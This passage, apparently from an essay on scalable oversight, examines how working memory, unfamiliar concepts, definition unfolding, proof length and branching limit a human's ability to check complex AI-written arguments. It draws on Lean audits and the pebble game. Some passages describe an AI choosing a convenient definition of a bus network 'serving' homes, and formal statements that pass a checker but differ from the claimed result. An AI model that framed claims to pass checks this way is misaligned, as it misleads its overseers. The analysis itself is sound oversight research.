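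People can group some things quickly. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, participants recalled organised sets of up to 12 items better than they would have recalled an ungrouped list of the same length. But the colours and shapes were already familiar, so participants only had to arrange them. Groups, or chunks, can also break up in memory. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* discusses experiments in which people recalled less when lists contained more items, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. The mathematical model that best fitted the results allowed some chunks to break up into their parts.

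Building an expert's stock of chunks takes much longer. SF needed about 100 sessions over six months before he could code 95% of the digits he heard, and he started with a runner's knowledge of race times. A second runner, whom Chase and Ericsson trained in SF's method, reached 68 digits after 286 sessions. Chase and Ericsson also describe a study of gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Over five weeks, beginners gradually stopped working out their strategies move by move and began to look for patterns they knew how to win from. Learning a single technical term should take less time than learning any of these skills, but probably more than the minute it takes to read a definition.

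Halford and colleagues note that people have to group the same elements into the same chunk each time they practice, so a term that changes its meaning partway through an argument is hard to learn as a unit. People also learn more from practice with breaks than from practice without them. *The effect of element interactivity and mental rehearsal on working memory* examines this in four experiments with 341 participants.

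Most of all, learners have to practise what they will later need to do. Delaney describes a woman with no experience of chess who learned in 50 hours to memorise chess positions. She could put the pieces back on their squares, but this skill was no use for playing. The forum discussion has a similar example about prime numbers, the whole numbers above one that are divisible only by one and themselves. The definition is easy to understand, but learners begin to see why anyone would care about primes only after meeting facts such as that every whole number above one breaks down into primes in exactly one way.

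### When a short answer is enough

Rafael Harth applies the same idea to dividing up a problem. He says a good subproblem has a short solution. By "solution" he means everything about the subproblem that matters to the whole problem. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour may learn more than anyone could summarise briefly. But if the subproblem is to judge one bishop move, and that move lets the opponent win quickly, the whole solution is that the move is terrible.

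His main illustration is a program of 900,000 lines. An amateur can write a correct 50-line procedure in an hour. At that rate, the program would take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for 100 amateurs who each work 30 hours a week. Harth thinks this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20, because every piece gets harder to write as the program around it grows. Suppose instead that the program splits into three parts of 300,000 lines, joined by interfaces, which are short descriptions of what one part provides to another. Each team then needs to know only its own part and two interfaces, so its job is barely harder than writing a separate program of that size. Harth admits that real programs seldom divide so neatly, and that finding the division is part of the work.

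He thinks much of human learning works this way. A subject feels complicated until the learner finds a way to divide it that hides most of the detail at every level. Factored cognition depends even more on short answers. In the version Harth describes, the helper has no memory between questions and can reply only briefly, so asking it to make more progress on the whole problem would be useless.

A short answer is enough if any two situations that share it also give the same result at the next step. For example, knowing that a driver went at 30 km/h and then 60 km/h is not enough to find the average speed. The average is 40 km/h if the driver covers the same distance at each speed, but 45 km/h if the driver spends the same time at each. The answer is enough if it also includes the time spent at each speed.

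Software has similar failures. Suppose one team promises a routine that sorts customer records by surname. The routine could leave people with the same surname in their earlier order, or it could shuffle them. If another team has already sorted the records by date and relies on that order within each surname, it needs the first kind of routine. The promise doesn't specify which kind it will be, although it was detailed enough for every other use.

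In Harth's sense, an answer that leaves out something relevant is not yet a solution. But the writer may not know what is relevant, because that depends on later steps that may not exist yet. In a malpractice case, for example, an expert may report only that a surgeon's treatment fell below the accepted standard. That is enough to decide whether the surgeon was at fault. To decide whether the fault caused the injury, the court also has to know what the surgeon did wrong.

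A physicist who thinks of velocity as one number can also go back to distance and time whenever a step requires it. An overseer who receives only the short answer to a subproblem has to notice that something is missing and then ask for more.

### Using a term by its rules

The overseer may not need to have the concept. People often use symbols correctly without thinking about what they mean, and the Lean kernel checks whole proofs this way. Chen and colleagues note that a beginner studying a written solution to a/b = c can look at a few elements at a time. To check that ab/b = cb follows, the beginner only has to see that each side now has an extra b.

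Trying to understand can even make learning harder at first. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some students learned to solve equations by doing the same thing to both sides, while others learned to move a term across and reverse its sign. The second group found the problems easier, although their rule shows less clearly why the step is valid. For the hardest material, Chen and colleagues think learners may have to learn the pieces by rote before they can understand how they fit together.

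Checking by rule works if the rule covers every case, states all its conditions and lets the checker see whether they hold. A well-known false proof shows what happens when a condition is missing. It starts with two equal nonzero numbers, a and b.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab, after multiplying both sides by a.
3. a² − b² = ab − b², after subtracting b² from both sides.
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), after factoring both sides.
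5. a + b = b, after cancelling a − b.
6. 2b = b, because a = b.
7. 2 = 1, after dividing both sides by b.

A checker who thinks that anything multiplying both sides can be cancelled will approve every line. The full rule allows this only if the cancelled quantity is not zero, and line 1 makes a − b zero. A checker who knows the full rule can find the error in line 5 without any deeper understanding of algebra. Everyone can tell that something went wrong because 2 = 1 is absurd, but in a field the checker has never studied, a false conclusion may seem no stranger than a true one.

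Many terms outside mathematics have no complete rules for applying them. A lawyer might say that a doctor was negligent if they departed from accepted practice without good reason. The checker must then decide what counts as accepted practice and a good reason. People who can answer such questions have usually seen many cases. A longer rule would add more words that need the same kind of judgement.

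Following a definition correctly also doesn't show that it is the right definition. Suppose an AI system proposes a bus network and defines a home as "served" if it is within 500 metres of a stop. It then correctly shows that the network serves 95% of homes. A checker who applies the definition will agree, even if some of those stops have only one bus a day. To object, the checker needs to know why people wanted homes to be served.

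Rules also take up room in memory. In the experiment with Chinese characters, each substitution was a simple replacement, but having to make the substitutions still lowered performance. When a step uses four unfamiliar terms, the checker has to apply four rules as well as check the inference. The checker can write the rules down and apply them one at a time, but each rule may mention more unfamiliar terms.

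## What happens when every concept is spelled out

An overseer who meets an unfamiliar term can replace it with its definition, then do the same for any unfamiliar terms in that definition. Unfolding means repeating this until only basic terms remain. In principle, anyone who knows the basic terms could then check the argument without learning any of its concepts.

Suppose someone who can only count wants to know what it means for 17 to be prime. A number is prime if it is greater than 1 and the only whole numbers that divide it are 1 and itself. A number a is greater than b if adding some positive whole number to b gives a, and a divides b if multiplying a by some whole number gives b. Multiplication is repeated addition, and addition is repeated counting. After four rounds of replacing terms with their definitions, the definition of "prime" mentions only counting, but it is much longer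 and includes the definition of addition twice, once for "greater" and once for "divides".

### How fast definitions grow

Suppose every definition uses b earlier terms, and the definitions are stacked d layers deep. Replacing a term with its definition gives b terms, replacing each of those gives b × b, and after d rounds there are up to bᵈ basic terms. With b = 3 and d = 8, one term expands into as many as 3⁸ = 6,561 basic terms, or about 20 pages of text. With 20 layers, the maximum is about 3.5 billion. The total is smaller if some terms reduce to basic ones in fewer rounds.

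Much of this text is repeated, so a writer can save space by defining each repeated part once. Suppose the eight-layer term draws on only three different terms in each layer below it. The writer then needs only 22 definitions, one for the term itself and three for each of the seven layers between it and the basic terms. These definitions contain 66 references to other terms, compared with 6,561 basic terms in the spelled-out text.

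The reader now has to remember what the 22 names mean. A reader who remembers every definition needs only 22 look-ups, while one who forgets each definition right after using it needs 3,280 to work through every level. But a definition that a reader remembers under a name is a concept, so sharing shortens the text by bringing back the concepts that unfolding should have removed.

An overseer doesn't always have to unfold every layer of definitions. In the linear algebra proof, checking claim 2 requires the definition of an eigenvector but not of a vector, so unfolding one layer is enough.

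Mathematicians have built stacks much deeper than eight layers. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured them in an October 2025 version of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. It had about 460,000 entries, mostly definitions and theorems with their proofs. For each entry, they calculated how many basic terms it would contain if they replaced every reference with what it refers to. This length roughly doubles with each layer, and the deepest stacks have about 300 layers. The longest entry when expanded, from algebraic geometry, would have about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

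The typical entry, as written, has between 50 and 120 words and symbols, whether it is near the bottom of the stack or near the top. One abbreviation from topology has only seven words and symbols but expands into about 10⁴⁸ basic terms. An overseer can therefore tell almost nothing from an entry's written length about how long it would be if fully spelled out.

These numbers overstate what a reader needs to understand a theorem, because they include the unfolded proofs of the results it builds on, which the reader can skip. Aksenov and colleagues also found that definitions alone save little space, which suggests that much of the saving comes from theorems that mathematicians prove once and reuse.

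### Proofs without lemmas

A lemma is a smaller result that someone proves once and then uses in a larger proof. In 1935 the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in the standard systems of logic, every use of a lemma can be replaced with the lemma's own proof. His theorem is called cut elimination because logicians call the use of a lemma a cut.

*Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, by Carbone and Semmes, explains that every statement in a proof without lemmas is part of the statement being proved, apart from the particular values filled in. The proof therefore can't bring in an idea from another field halfway through, which makes it attractive to an overseer.

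Spelling out every concept makes an argument longer. If a proof uses one lemma twice, the proof of that lemma uses another lemma twice, and so on through 30 lemmas, the last lemma's proof appears 2³⁰ times, or over a billion, when everything is written out. Carbone and Semmes give the example of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if someone puts n + 1 balls into n boxes, at least one box holds two or more balls. This is obvious, but in the simplest kind of logic, a proof has to work with separate yes-or-no statements such as "ball 3 is in box 5", and there are 110 of these for ten boxes. Without lemmas, the length of the proof grows exponentially with n, rather than no faster than a fixed power of n.

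In richer logics the growth can be much worse, because removing one lemma can create new ones that also have to be removed. Exponential growth turns a proof of n steps into one of about 2ⁿ steps. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the exponent can itself be a power of two, with another power of two above it, and no fixed number of levels is enough for every proof.

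Aryal also measured how much lemmas save in real proofs. He removed the intermediate claims inside each proof but left the library's other theorems in place, so his figures are mostly much smaller than those of Aksenov and colleagues. A few Mathlib proofs would become 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times longer. But in every collection he studied, reusing the author's intermediate claims could halve the length of at most 2.3% of proofs. In Mathlib, 74% of these claims are used only once, so removing them would not make the proof longer. They may still help a reader, who can check such a claim, forget its proof and continue from the result.

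AI-written proofs use lemmas less well. Aryal compared Mathlib with a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. In OpenAI's sample, 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available from naming repeated pieces, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Part of this gap comes from automatic commands that fill in routine steps. In proofs without such commands, the figures are 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

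Human authors also leave repetition in their proofs. One Mathlib proof, which calculates a single number from an 8-by-8 table, has 561,653 steps because a command generated the same pieces of reasoning repeatedly. Naming the repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052 steps, and storing each different piece once would reduce it to 8,156. A computer can keep track of all the stored pieces, but a person who can relate about four things at a time would have to keep looking them up.

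Some proofs have no repeated reasoning that a new concept could shorten. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of proving that no choice of values makes a formula of yes-or-no variables true. For most such formulas, researchers believe that even the shortest proof has to go through an exponential number of cases. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values, and no new concept would make the proof short enough for a person to read.

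### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos gave two examples of short arguments that become much longer when everything is spelled out. The first, from 1984, is an inference that takes a few pages to prove with a handful of lemmas. Aryal notes that without lemmas, the proof would be too long to write down in the physical universe. The second, from *A curious inference* (Boolos, 1987), can't be kept short with lemmas alone. The reader also needs a concept that can't be expressed in first-order logic, the standard language for formal proofs. First-order logic can make claims about all things of some kind, such as all numbers, but not about all properties of those things.

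Benzmüller and Kerber's *A Lost Proof* sets out the argument in symbols alone. The argument is easier to follow if we take it to be about whole numbers. It uses a rule f, which turns two numbers into one, and a property D, which a number may have.

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If a number has property D, so does the next number.

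The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D.

Almost everyone can see that this is right. By premises 4 and 5, D is true of 1, then of 2, and so on through all the numbers, including f(5, 5). But "and so on" is not a step in first-order logic, and the five premises don't include the principle that a property passed along in this way belongs to every number. A direct proof therefore has to apply premise 5 once for each number up to f(5, 5).

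That number is enormous. Premises 1 and 2 imply that f(1, x) = 2x. Adding premise 3 makes f(2, x) equal to 2 to the power x, so f(2, 4) = 16. f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 3) = 16 and f(3, 4) = 65,536. f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is larger still. Each step of the direct proof relates only a number and its successor, so a child could check any one step, but nobody could write them all out.

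The short proof needs a few definitions. A property is inductive if 1 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. A number is reachable if it has every inductive property. Premises 4 and 5 mean that D is inductive, so every reachable number has D. The rest of the proof shows that f(5, 5) is reachable.

We call n good if "f(n, x) is reachable" is an inductive property of x. The number 1 is good, because f(1, 1) is 2, which is reachable, and f(1, x) goes up by 2 each time x goes up by 1. If n is good, then n + 1 is good too. First, f(n + 1, 1) is also 2. Second, if f(n + 1, x) is reachable, it has every inductive property, including the one that makes n good, so f(n, f(n + 1, x)) is reachable. By premise 3, this is the same number as f(n + 1, x + 1). Since 1 is good, so are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Because 5 is good, f(5, 1) is reachable, and so are f(5, 2), f(5, 3), f(5, 4) and f(5,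 5).

A full version of Boolos's proof takes a page or two. *Boolos Curious Inference* divides it into fourteen lemmas, each of which a computer verifies quickly. The proof can't be translated into first-order logic because "reachable" refers to every property at once. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that allowing lemmas in first-order logic would not help, since the lemma the proof needs can't be stated there. According to Ketland, the logician Kurt Gödel noticed in 1936 that moving to a richer logic can shorten proofs enormously.

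An experiment with automatic theorem provers suggests that the hard part is finding the concept. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to several provers, and none could solve it. When the researchers supplied two definitions similar to those above, the provers found the lemmas and the proof by themselves. With a single combined definition, one prover needed only a few milliseconds.

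The short proof is still hard for people to check. To confirm that n + 1 is good if n is good, the reader has to treat "f(n, x) is reachable" as a property, even though "reachable" is itself defined in terms of all properties. The difficulty is this unfamiliar way of thinking, rather than the number of steps, as in the long proof. Boolos designed his example to be extreme, and Aryal found nothing close to its growth in real libraries. But his example shows that a correct argument can be a page long for someone with the right concept and impossible to write out for someone who accepts only basic terms.

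### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker handles both problems by having a computer check the steps and keep track of the concepts. Lean stores each definition and theorem under a name and unfolds a definition only when a step depends on it. Its kernel can therefore check millions of lines without errors from fatigue or forgotten terms.

A person still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one people care about, because the symbols may not mean what they seem to. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result, so 2 − 3 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero. The proof is sound, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction will draw a false conclusion from it.

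Aryal describes a gap between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. For one estimate, the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the Lean result cited in support uses five. The stricter requirement excludes some functions that the paper's estimate covers. Lean's kernel checked the result correctly, but it doesn't show that the paper's estimate is true.

Writing the statement is hard even for specialists. *VeriBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems verify computer programs, finds that formulating the right theorem is at least as big an obstacle as proving it.

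The proof that settled the invariant subspace problem shows what a careful check of a statement involves. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that Anthropic released the five-page paper by Claude in December 2026 and that its Lean version passed the machine check. The problem extends the idea of an eigenvector. If v is an eigenvector of an operator T, then T turns every multiple of v into another multiple of v, so it never takes a vector off that line. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat region through zero that T never takes a vector out of. The problem is set in the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space. It asks whether every operator that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. Claude proved that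 the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) unfolds the Lean statement to see whether it matches the problem. The auditors first checked that it concerns a Hilbert space and not just any Banach space, which has lengths but need not have angles. Mathematicians had already built counterexamples on Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a Lean proof about Banach spaces would also have passed the kernel but repeated an old result.

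They then checked the word "closed". A subspace is closed if it contains every vector that its members get arbitrarily close to. Without this word, the answer changes from no to yes. For any operator T and nonzero vector v, the finite sums of multiples of v, Tv, T²v and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself. This subspace is too small to fill the whole space, so every operator has an invariant subspace if it doesn't have to be closed. When the auditors removed "closed" from the statement, Lean correctly rejected the proof.

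Three separate programs checked the 55,855 definitions and results that the theorem depends on. The auditors concentrated on the few conditions in the theorem's statement, unfolding them only as far as Mathlib's own definitions, and did not read the proof line by line. This is much less work than following the argument, but it requires knowing why angles and closedness matter. A reader who knew only logic and school algebra could follow every replacement of a term by its definition and still not know what to look for.

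The proof of VP ≠ VNP, from November 2026, is much longer. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both have many more terms. Determinants can be calculated quickly, but the theorem rules out any comparably fast method for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications. OpenAI and Anthropic released separate proofs on the same day, both with Lean versions, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Anthropic's has about 70 pages of text and 73,000 lines of Lean, as kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports.

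NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's note that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." The machine checks establish the formal theorem without a human reading the proof, but Anthropic points out that they don't show that the formal statements capture everything in the paper. To check that, someone has to compare the Lean definitions of the permanent and of a calculation with the usual ones.

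In mathematics, then, an overseer can be sure of a theorem without being able to follow a single step of its proof, as long as a machine has checked the proof and someone can confirm that the statement is right. The overseer may still not understand why the theorem holds, which many mathematicians care about more. Scholze says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that human understanding is the goal of mathematical research. Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made the same point in a statement in September 2026. For the invariant subspace problem, the mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published an explanation for human readers that goes through Claude's construction step by step.

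An overseer may also need to understand a result in order to use it. Lean can confirm that the result follows from certain conditions, but whoever uses it has to know whether those conditions hold in their case.

### Arguments with no formal version

Even in mathematics, many arguments have no machine-checked version. Aryal reports that only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's public library have one. People have to check the rest by reading the proofs, and they sometimes miss errors. Software could in principle have formal proofs too, since programs follow exact rules. But Yao (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still so expensive to write that companies rarely use it in their products. AI systems are making formal proofs cheaper to write, so more mathematics and software will probably have them in future.

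Making formal proofs easier to produce will help much less with transit plans and malpractice claims. Lean can show that a timetable never puts a driver on two buses at once. But a forecast that enough people will ride those buses rests on surveys, past experience and guesses about behavior, which can make it more or less likely but can't prove it. An AI system could still write the argument in Lean by listing the forecast as a premise. The kernel would confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the overseer would still have to decide whether to believe the forecast.

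The same happens with a word like "negligent", which has no complete rule for applying it. A formal proof could start from the premise that the surgeon was negligent. Lean would then check only the short inference from that premise to the verdict, and probably nobody disputed that inference.

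## What branching adds to the load on memory

The main conclusion of an argument about surgeons or bus routes usually depends on two or three subclaims, each with its own support. While reading the support for the second subclaim, the overseer has to remember what they concluded about the first. This can overload memory even if every step is easy and every concept is familiar.

In a chain, each conclusion follows from the one just before it, so the reader only has to remember the latest result.

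### The pebble game

Computer scientists have a way to count how many results someone has to remember at once. In the pebble game, as Nordström (2015), in *New Wine into Old Wineskins*, explains, a pebble on a step of a calculation means that the computer is keeping the result of that step in memory. For a reader, a pebble stands for one statement held in mind. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant (1977), in *On Time Versus Space*, give three rules, which for an argument come to this:

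1. The player may put a pebble on a starting premise at any time.
2. The player may put a pebble on a conclusion only when all its premises have pebbles.
3. The player may take a pebble away at any time.

The aim is to get a pebble onto the main conclusion while using as few pebbles as possible at once. A chain of any length needs only two. The player puts pebbles on the first and second statements, moves the first pebble to the third statement, moves the second pebble to the fourth, and so on.

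A small malpractice argument shows what changes when an argument branches. It has four starting premises:

- A: The guideline requires antibiotics in the first hour.
- B: The surgeon ordered them in the fifth hour.
- C: The infection reached the bone in the third hour.
- D: These antibiotics stop this infection within an hour.

A and B together give E, that the surgeon broke the guideline. C and D give F, that antibiotics in the first hour would have saved the bone. E and F give the main conclusion, G, that breaking the guideline caused the damage to the bone.

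| Move | Statements with pebbles afterwards | Number of pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Put pebbles on A and B | A, B | 2 |
| Put a pebble on E | A, B, E | 3 |
| Take away A and B | E | 1 |
| Put pebbles on C and D | E, C, D | 3 |
| Put a pebble on F | E, C, D, F | 4 |
| Take away C and D | E, F | 2 |
| Put a pebble on G | E, F, G | 3 |

The player needs four pebbles, whatever the order of play. Suppose F is the later of the two subclaims to get its pebble. At that moment C, D and F all have pebbles, and E must have one too, because the player will need it for G. The same reasoning applies if E comes later.

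Each time the number of starting premises doubles, the player needs one more pebble. *Fractional Pebbling Game Lower Bounds* (2013) describes a strategy in which the player finishes one half of the tree, leaves a pebble on its conclusion, and then works through the other half as if it were the whole tree. According to *Towards an Optimal Separation of Space and Length in Resolution* (2008), the player needs exactly h + 2 pebbles if every conclusion has two premises and every starting premise is h steps below the main conclusion. The malpractice argument has h = 2. An argument with 1,024 starting premises has h = 10, so it needs 12 pebbles, although it contains 2,047 statements.

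Some versions of the game let the player slide a pebble from a premise to its conclusion. Van Emde Boas and van Leeuwen prove in *Move Rules and Trade-Offs in the Pebble Game* that sliding saves exactly one pebble in any argument with at least one step. But a person checking a step can't drop any of its premises until they have compared the conclusion with all of them, so the stricter rule, which forbids sliding, fits an overseer better.

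Twelve pebbles are enough only if the player takes the branches in a good order. Suppose a report on the same argument sets out all 1,024 pieces of evidence first, then all the subclaims that rest directly on them, and so on up to the verdict. A reader who followed it in that order from memory would need 1,025 pebbles. Order also matters when the branches are unequal. If one branch needs five pebbles and the other three, a reader who takes the harder branch first needs five, while a reader who starts with the easier branch needs six, because they have to remember its result while working through the harder one.

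Readers can also accept a subclaim provisionally and check its support later, as mathematicians often do with a lemma. The pebble game represents this with white pebbles, which the player may put on any statement at any time but may remove only when all that statement's premises have pebbles. With white pebbles, the player needs 8 pebbles instead of 12 for the argument with 1,024 premises, but still needs 4 for the malpractice argument. Readers have to remember which statements have white pebbles, because if they forget one, they will have accepted a claim without checking it.

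### Premises that several branches share

In a tree, each result supports only one further conclusion, but most real arguments use some results more than once. A reader who needs the same result in two places can keep it in mind throughout, write it down, or prove it again.

Proving a result again each time it is needed can take many more steps than remembering it. Suppose an argument starts from two premises and has ten layers of two results each, and every result depends on both results in the layer below. A reader who always keeps the two latest results needs four pebbles and reaches a result in the top layer in 19 steps. A reader who proves each result afresh needs 1,023 steps, and each extra layer roughly doubles that number. This reader also needs 12 pebbles, because without sharing, the argument is a full tree with ten layers.

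Sharing premises can also make a short argument as demanding as a long one. In a pyramid, each statement above the bottom row rests on the two neighbouring statements below it, so neighbouring conclusions share a premise. *Hardness of Approximation in PSPACE and Separation Results for Pebble Games* (2023) gives h + 2 as the number of pebbles needed for a pyramid of height h, the same as for a full tree of that height. A pyramid of height 10 therefore needs 12 pebbles, as many as the full tree, although the pyramid has only 66 statements and the tree has 2,047.

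Hopcroft and colleagues proved that if no step has more than some fixed number of premises, the number of pebbles an argument needs grows no faster than the number of statements divided by its logarithm. For a million statements, this ratio is about 50,000, though the theorem allows for a constant factor. A full tree with about a million statements needs only 21 pebbles. Nordström reports that other researchers found arguments that need about as many pebbles as the theorem allows, so heavy sharing can make an argument impossible to follow from memory, whatever order the reader takes the steps in.

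A player who uses few pebbles often has to prove the same things repeatedly. Van Emde Boas and van Leeuwen give a simple example, a chain of results in which each result also supports a side conclusion. With ten results and two pebbles, the player can reach every side conclusion in 20 moves. If the player may slide pebbles, one pebble is enough, but sliding it to a side conclusion takes it off the chain, so the player has to start the chain again to reach the next one. That takes 2 + 3 + … + 11 = 65 moves.

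In some artificial arguments, having one fewer pebble greatly increases the number of moves needed. In one with a few hundred statements, a player with 11 pebbles has to visit each statement only once. With ten, the player has to clear the board for every conclusion in the last row and rebuild what lies beneath it, which contains a smaller argument with the same problem. The player then needs at least 3.6 million moves. Nobody knows how often ordinary arguments resemble these, but a reader who keeps going back to earlier pages may have a mild form of the same problem, with slightly too little memory to avoid repeating work.

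*Tree Evaluation Is in Space O(log n · log log n)*, by Cook and Mertz, shows that computers can evaluate trees with less memory than the pebble game requires. Using an idea from earlier researchers, they calculate with memory that already holds other values and then restore those values. This requires much recalculation.

### Reasoning by cases

An argument also branches when a premise leaves several possibilities open. Suppose an overseer learns two facts about a city's plans. Either the bridge closes or the bus depot moves, but not both. Either the bridge closes or fares rise, but not both. This leaves two possibilities. If the bridge closes, the depot stays and fares don't rise. If the bridge stays open, the depot moves and fares rise. In both cases, the depot moves exactly when fares rise.

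Removing "but not both" from the two sentences makes them shorter but raises the number of possibilities from two to five. If the bridge closes, the depot may or may not move and fares may or may not rise, which gives four possibilities. In the fifth, the bridge stays open, the depot moves and fares rise. The earlier conclusion no longer follows, because the bridge could close and the depot move while fares stay the same. A reader who considered only the two original possibilities would still accept the conclusion.

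The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by imagining such possibilities, and that each one takes up room in working memory. He and his colleagues found that people are slower and make more mistakes when they have to consider more possibilities. In experiments with pairs of "or" sentences, people did worse when "or" allowed both options to be true than when it allowed only one. A typical mistake was to draw a conclusion that was true in some of the possibilities and overlook the others.

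The number of cases can grow as fast as the length of a fully unfolded definition. Ten independent questions with two answers each produce 1,024 cases. A proof by cases has to reach the same conclusion in all of them, so the reader only needs to remember which cases are done and doesn't have to combine their results. But anything the reader works out while assuming that the bridge closes is true only under that assumption. The reader has to remember the assumption along with the result, or they might use the result in a case where it is false.

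An experiment with logic formulas lets researchers compare this kind of difficulty with the length of a proof. In *Reasoning Processes in Propositional Logic*, Strannegård, Ulfsbäcker and colleagues (2010) showed 80 formulas to eight computer science students who had studied logic. Half were tautologies, formulas that are true in every case, such as "p or not p". The students had 45 seconds to decide, without aids, whether each formula was a tautology. They were more accurate on the formulas that were not tautologies. This may be because finding one case in which a formula is false is enough to show that it is not a tautology, while a tautology has to hold in every case.

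The researchers then wrote two proof systems with limited memory, one for showing that a formula is a tautology and one for showing that it isn't. The systems include models of working memory and of the facts and procedures a person has learned. The length of the shortest proof in the matching system correlated with how long students took to answer correctly, at 0.89 for tautologies and 0.87 for the other formulas, where 1 would be a perfect match. The study tested only eight students, all trained in logic, and people without that training might work quite differently. But the result supports the idea that the number of steps a person with limited memory has to take is a good measure of difficulty, at least for short formulas.

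Strannegård, Engström and colleagues (2013) show in *Reasoning About Truth in First-Order Logic* how such a system can handle branches with very little memory. They designed it to study how ten students judged 50 statements about small networks of coloured points. One statement means that some point has no link to any blue point. The proof picks point 3, then goes through the four points in turn, crossing each off once it is shown to be either not blue or not linked to point 3. Parts of the statement that the reader hasn't looked at yet stay in a closed box, which counts as one simple item.

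As in a chain, a checker of such a proof has to compare at most two neighbouring lines at a time. However, each line has to include everything that is still unfinished, in this case the chosen point and the points left to check. An AI system could write almost any branching argument as a chain in this way. Checking the argument would need only two pebbles, but each pebble would stand for a longer and longer line.

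### Experiments and theories about combining results

Kaba, Küçükkolbaşı and Destan (2026), in *Decisions under Narrative Complexity*, tested how people cope with longer and more tangled explanations. They recruited 1,800 adults representative of the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant had two minutes to study each of three short stories about causes and effects. In the simplest version of one story, cheaper energy (a) leads to more automated production (b), which leads to fewer defects (c). Another version added a fourth variable (d) to the end of the chain. A version with five variables also had a branch, so that c affected both d and e. The last version had only three variables, but b and c affected each other.

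Participants then started with a bonus of $10 and could pay $5 to try to reduce c by increasing b. Paying was the right choice in every version. With the simplest stories, people made the wrong choice 21% of the time. Adding a fourth variable made no clear difference. The version with five variables raised the error rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and the loop raised it by about 4.5.

We can't learn much about branching from the effect of five variables, because the story was longer as well as branched. Its branch was also an easy one, with one cause and two effects. A reader can follow each effect in turn without combining them, whereas the malpractice argument requires the reader to combine two results. Also, neither d nor e mattered to the choice. The experiment does suggest, however, that material a reader doesn't need can still cause mistakes.

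A loop can't be played in the pebble game, since b would have to get its pebble before c, and c before b. Kaba and colleagues conclude that people find loops harder than long chains because they can't consider the two links one at a time. The evidence for the choice itself is weak, because the gap between the loop and the five-variable story is about one percentage point, less than the margin of uncertainty around either figure. The gap is wider on a direct question about how b affects c, where errors rose from 11% by 5.3 points for the loop and 2.2 points for the five-variable story. The paper's summary gives larger increases in comprehension errors for both.

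The wording of the stories mattered at least as much as their structure. In one set, the variables had invented names such as "aetheric energy flux". With the simplest structure, people chose wrongly 26% of the time in these stories, compared with 18% in the stories about factories or immigration. With a loop, they chose wrongly 34% of the time. Unfamiliar terms seem to make it harder to remember which thing affects which, apart from any difficulty in understanding what the terms mean. In the immigration stories, the structure made almost no difference to the error rate, perhaps because people answered from their existing political beliefs. An overseer who already has an opinion about an argument's conclusion may likewise pay little attention to the steps leading to it.

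*Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) offers a theory of what people do with results they will need later. In one example, a man is choosing between two suits. The first scores 10 for quality and 3 for fit, and the second scores 2 and 8. He cares equally about quality and fit. If he can think about four numbers at once, he sees immediately that the first suit is better. If he can manage only two, he compares the quality scores and stores the result, that the first suit is ahead by 8. He then compares the fit scores and stores that it is behind by 5. He retrieves both results and finds that the first suit is ahead by 3 overall. If he can think about only one number at a time, he can't make any of these comparisons.

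This calculation has the same shape as the malpractice argument, with four premises and two intermediate results, but two units of memory are enough for it, while the malpractice argument needs four pebbles. Part of the difference arises because Akerlof and colleagues don't count the conclusion that the person is considering. The rest comes from their assumption that long-term memory is unlimited and reliable, so the result for quality takes up no units while the man thinks about fit. In this theory, a branching argument takes more steps, but the results set aside along the way take up no units.

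Intermediate results add nothing to the load on memory only if the person has a concept for each of them. Akerlof and colleagues assume that people can store a result only if they already have a concept for it. Suppose the man has concepts for "better quality" and "better fit" but not for exact differences. He can still choose easily if one suit is better in both respects. With the two suits above, he learns only that the first is better in one way and worse in the other, and strict reasoning can't take him any further. He may then jump to a conclusion based on quality alone.

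The theory is supported by proofs rather than an experiment, but it shows how unfamiliar concepts and branching make each other worse. A lawyer can keep "the surgeon was negligent" in memory as one item while reading about the cause of the injury. An overseer who has just learned the legal meaning of negligence may also have to remember the definition and the facts that satisfy it.

### How well pebbles describe a mind

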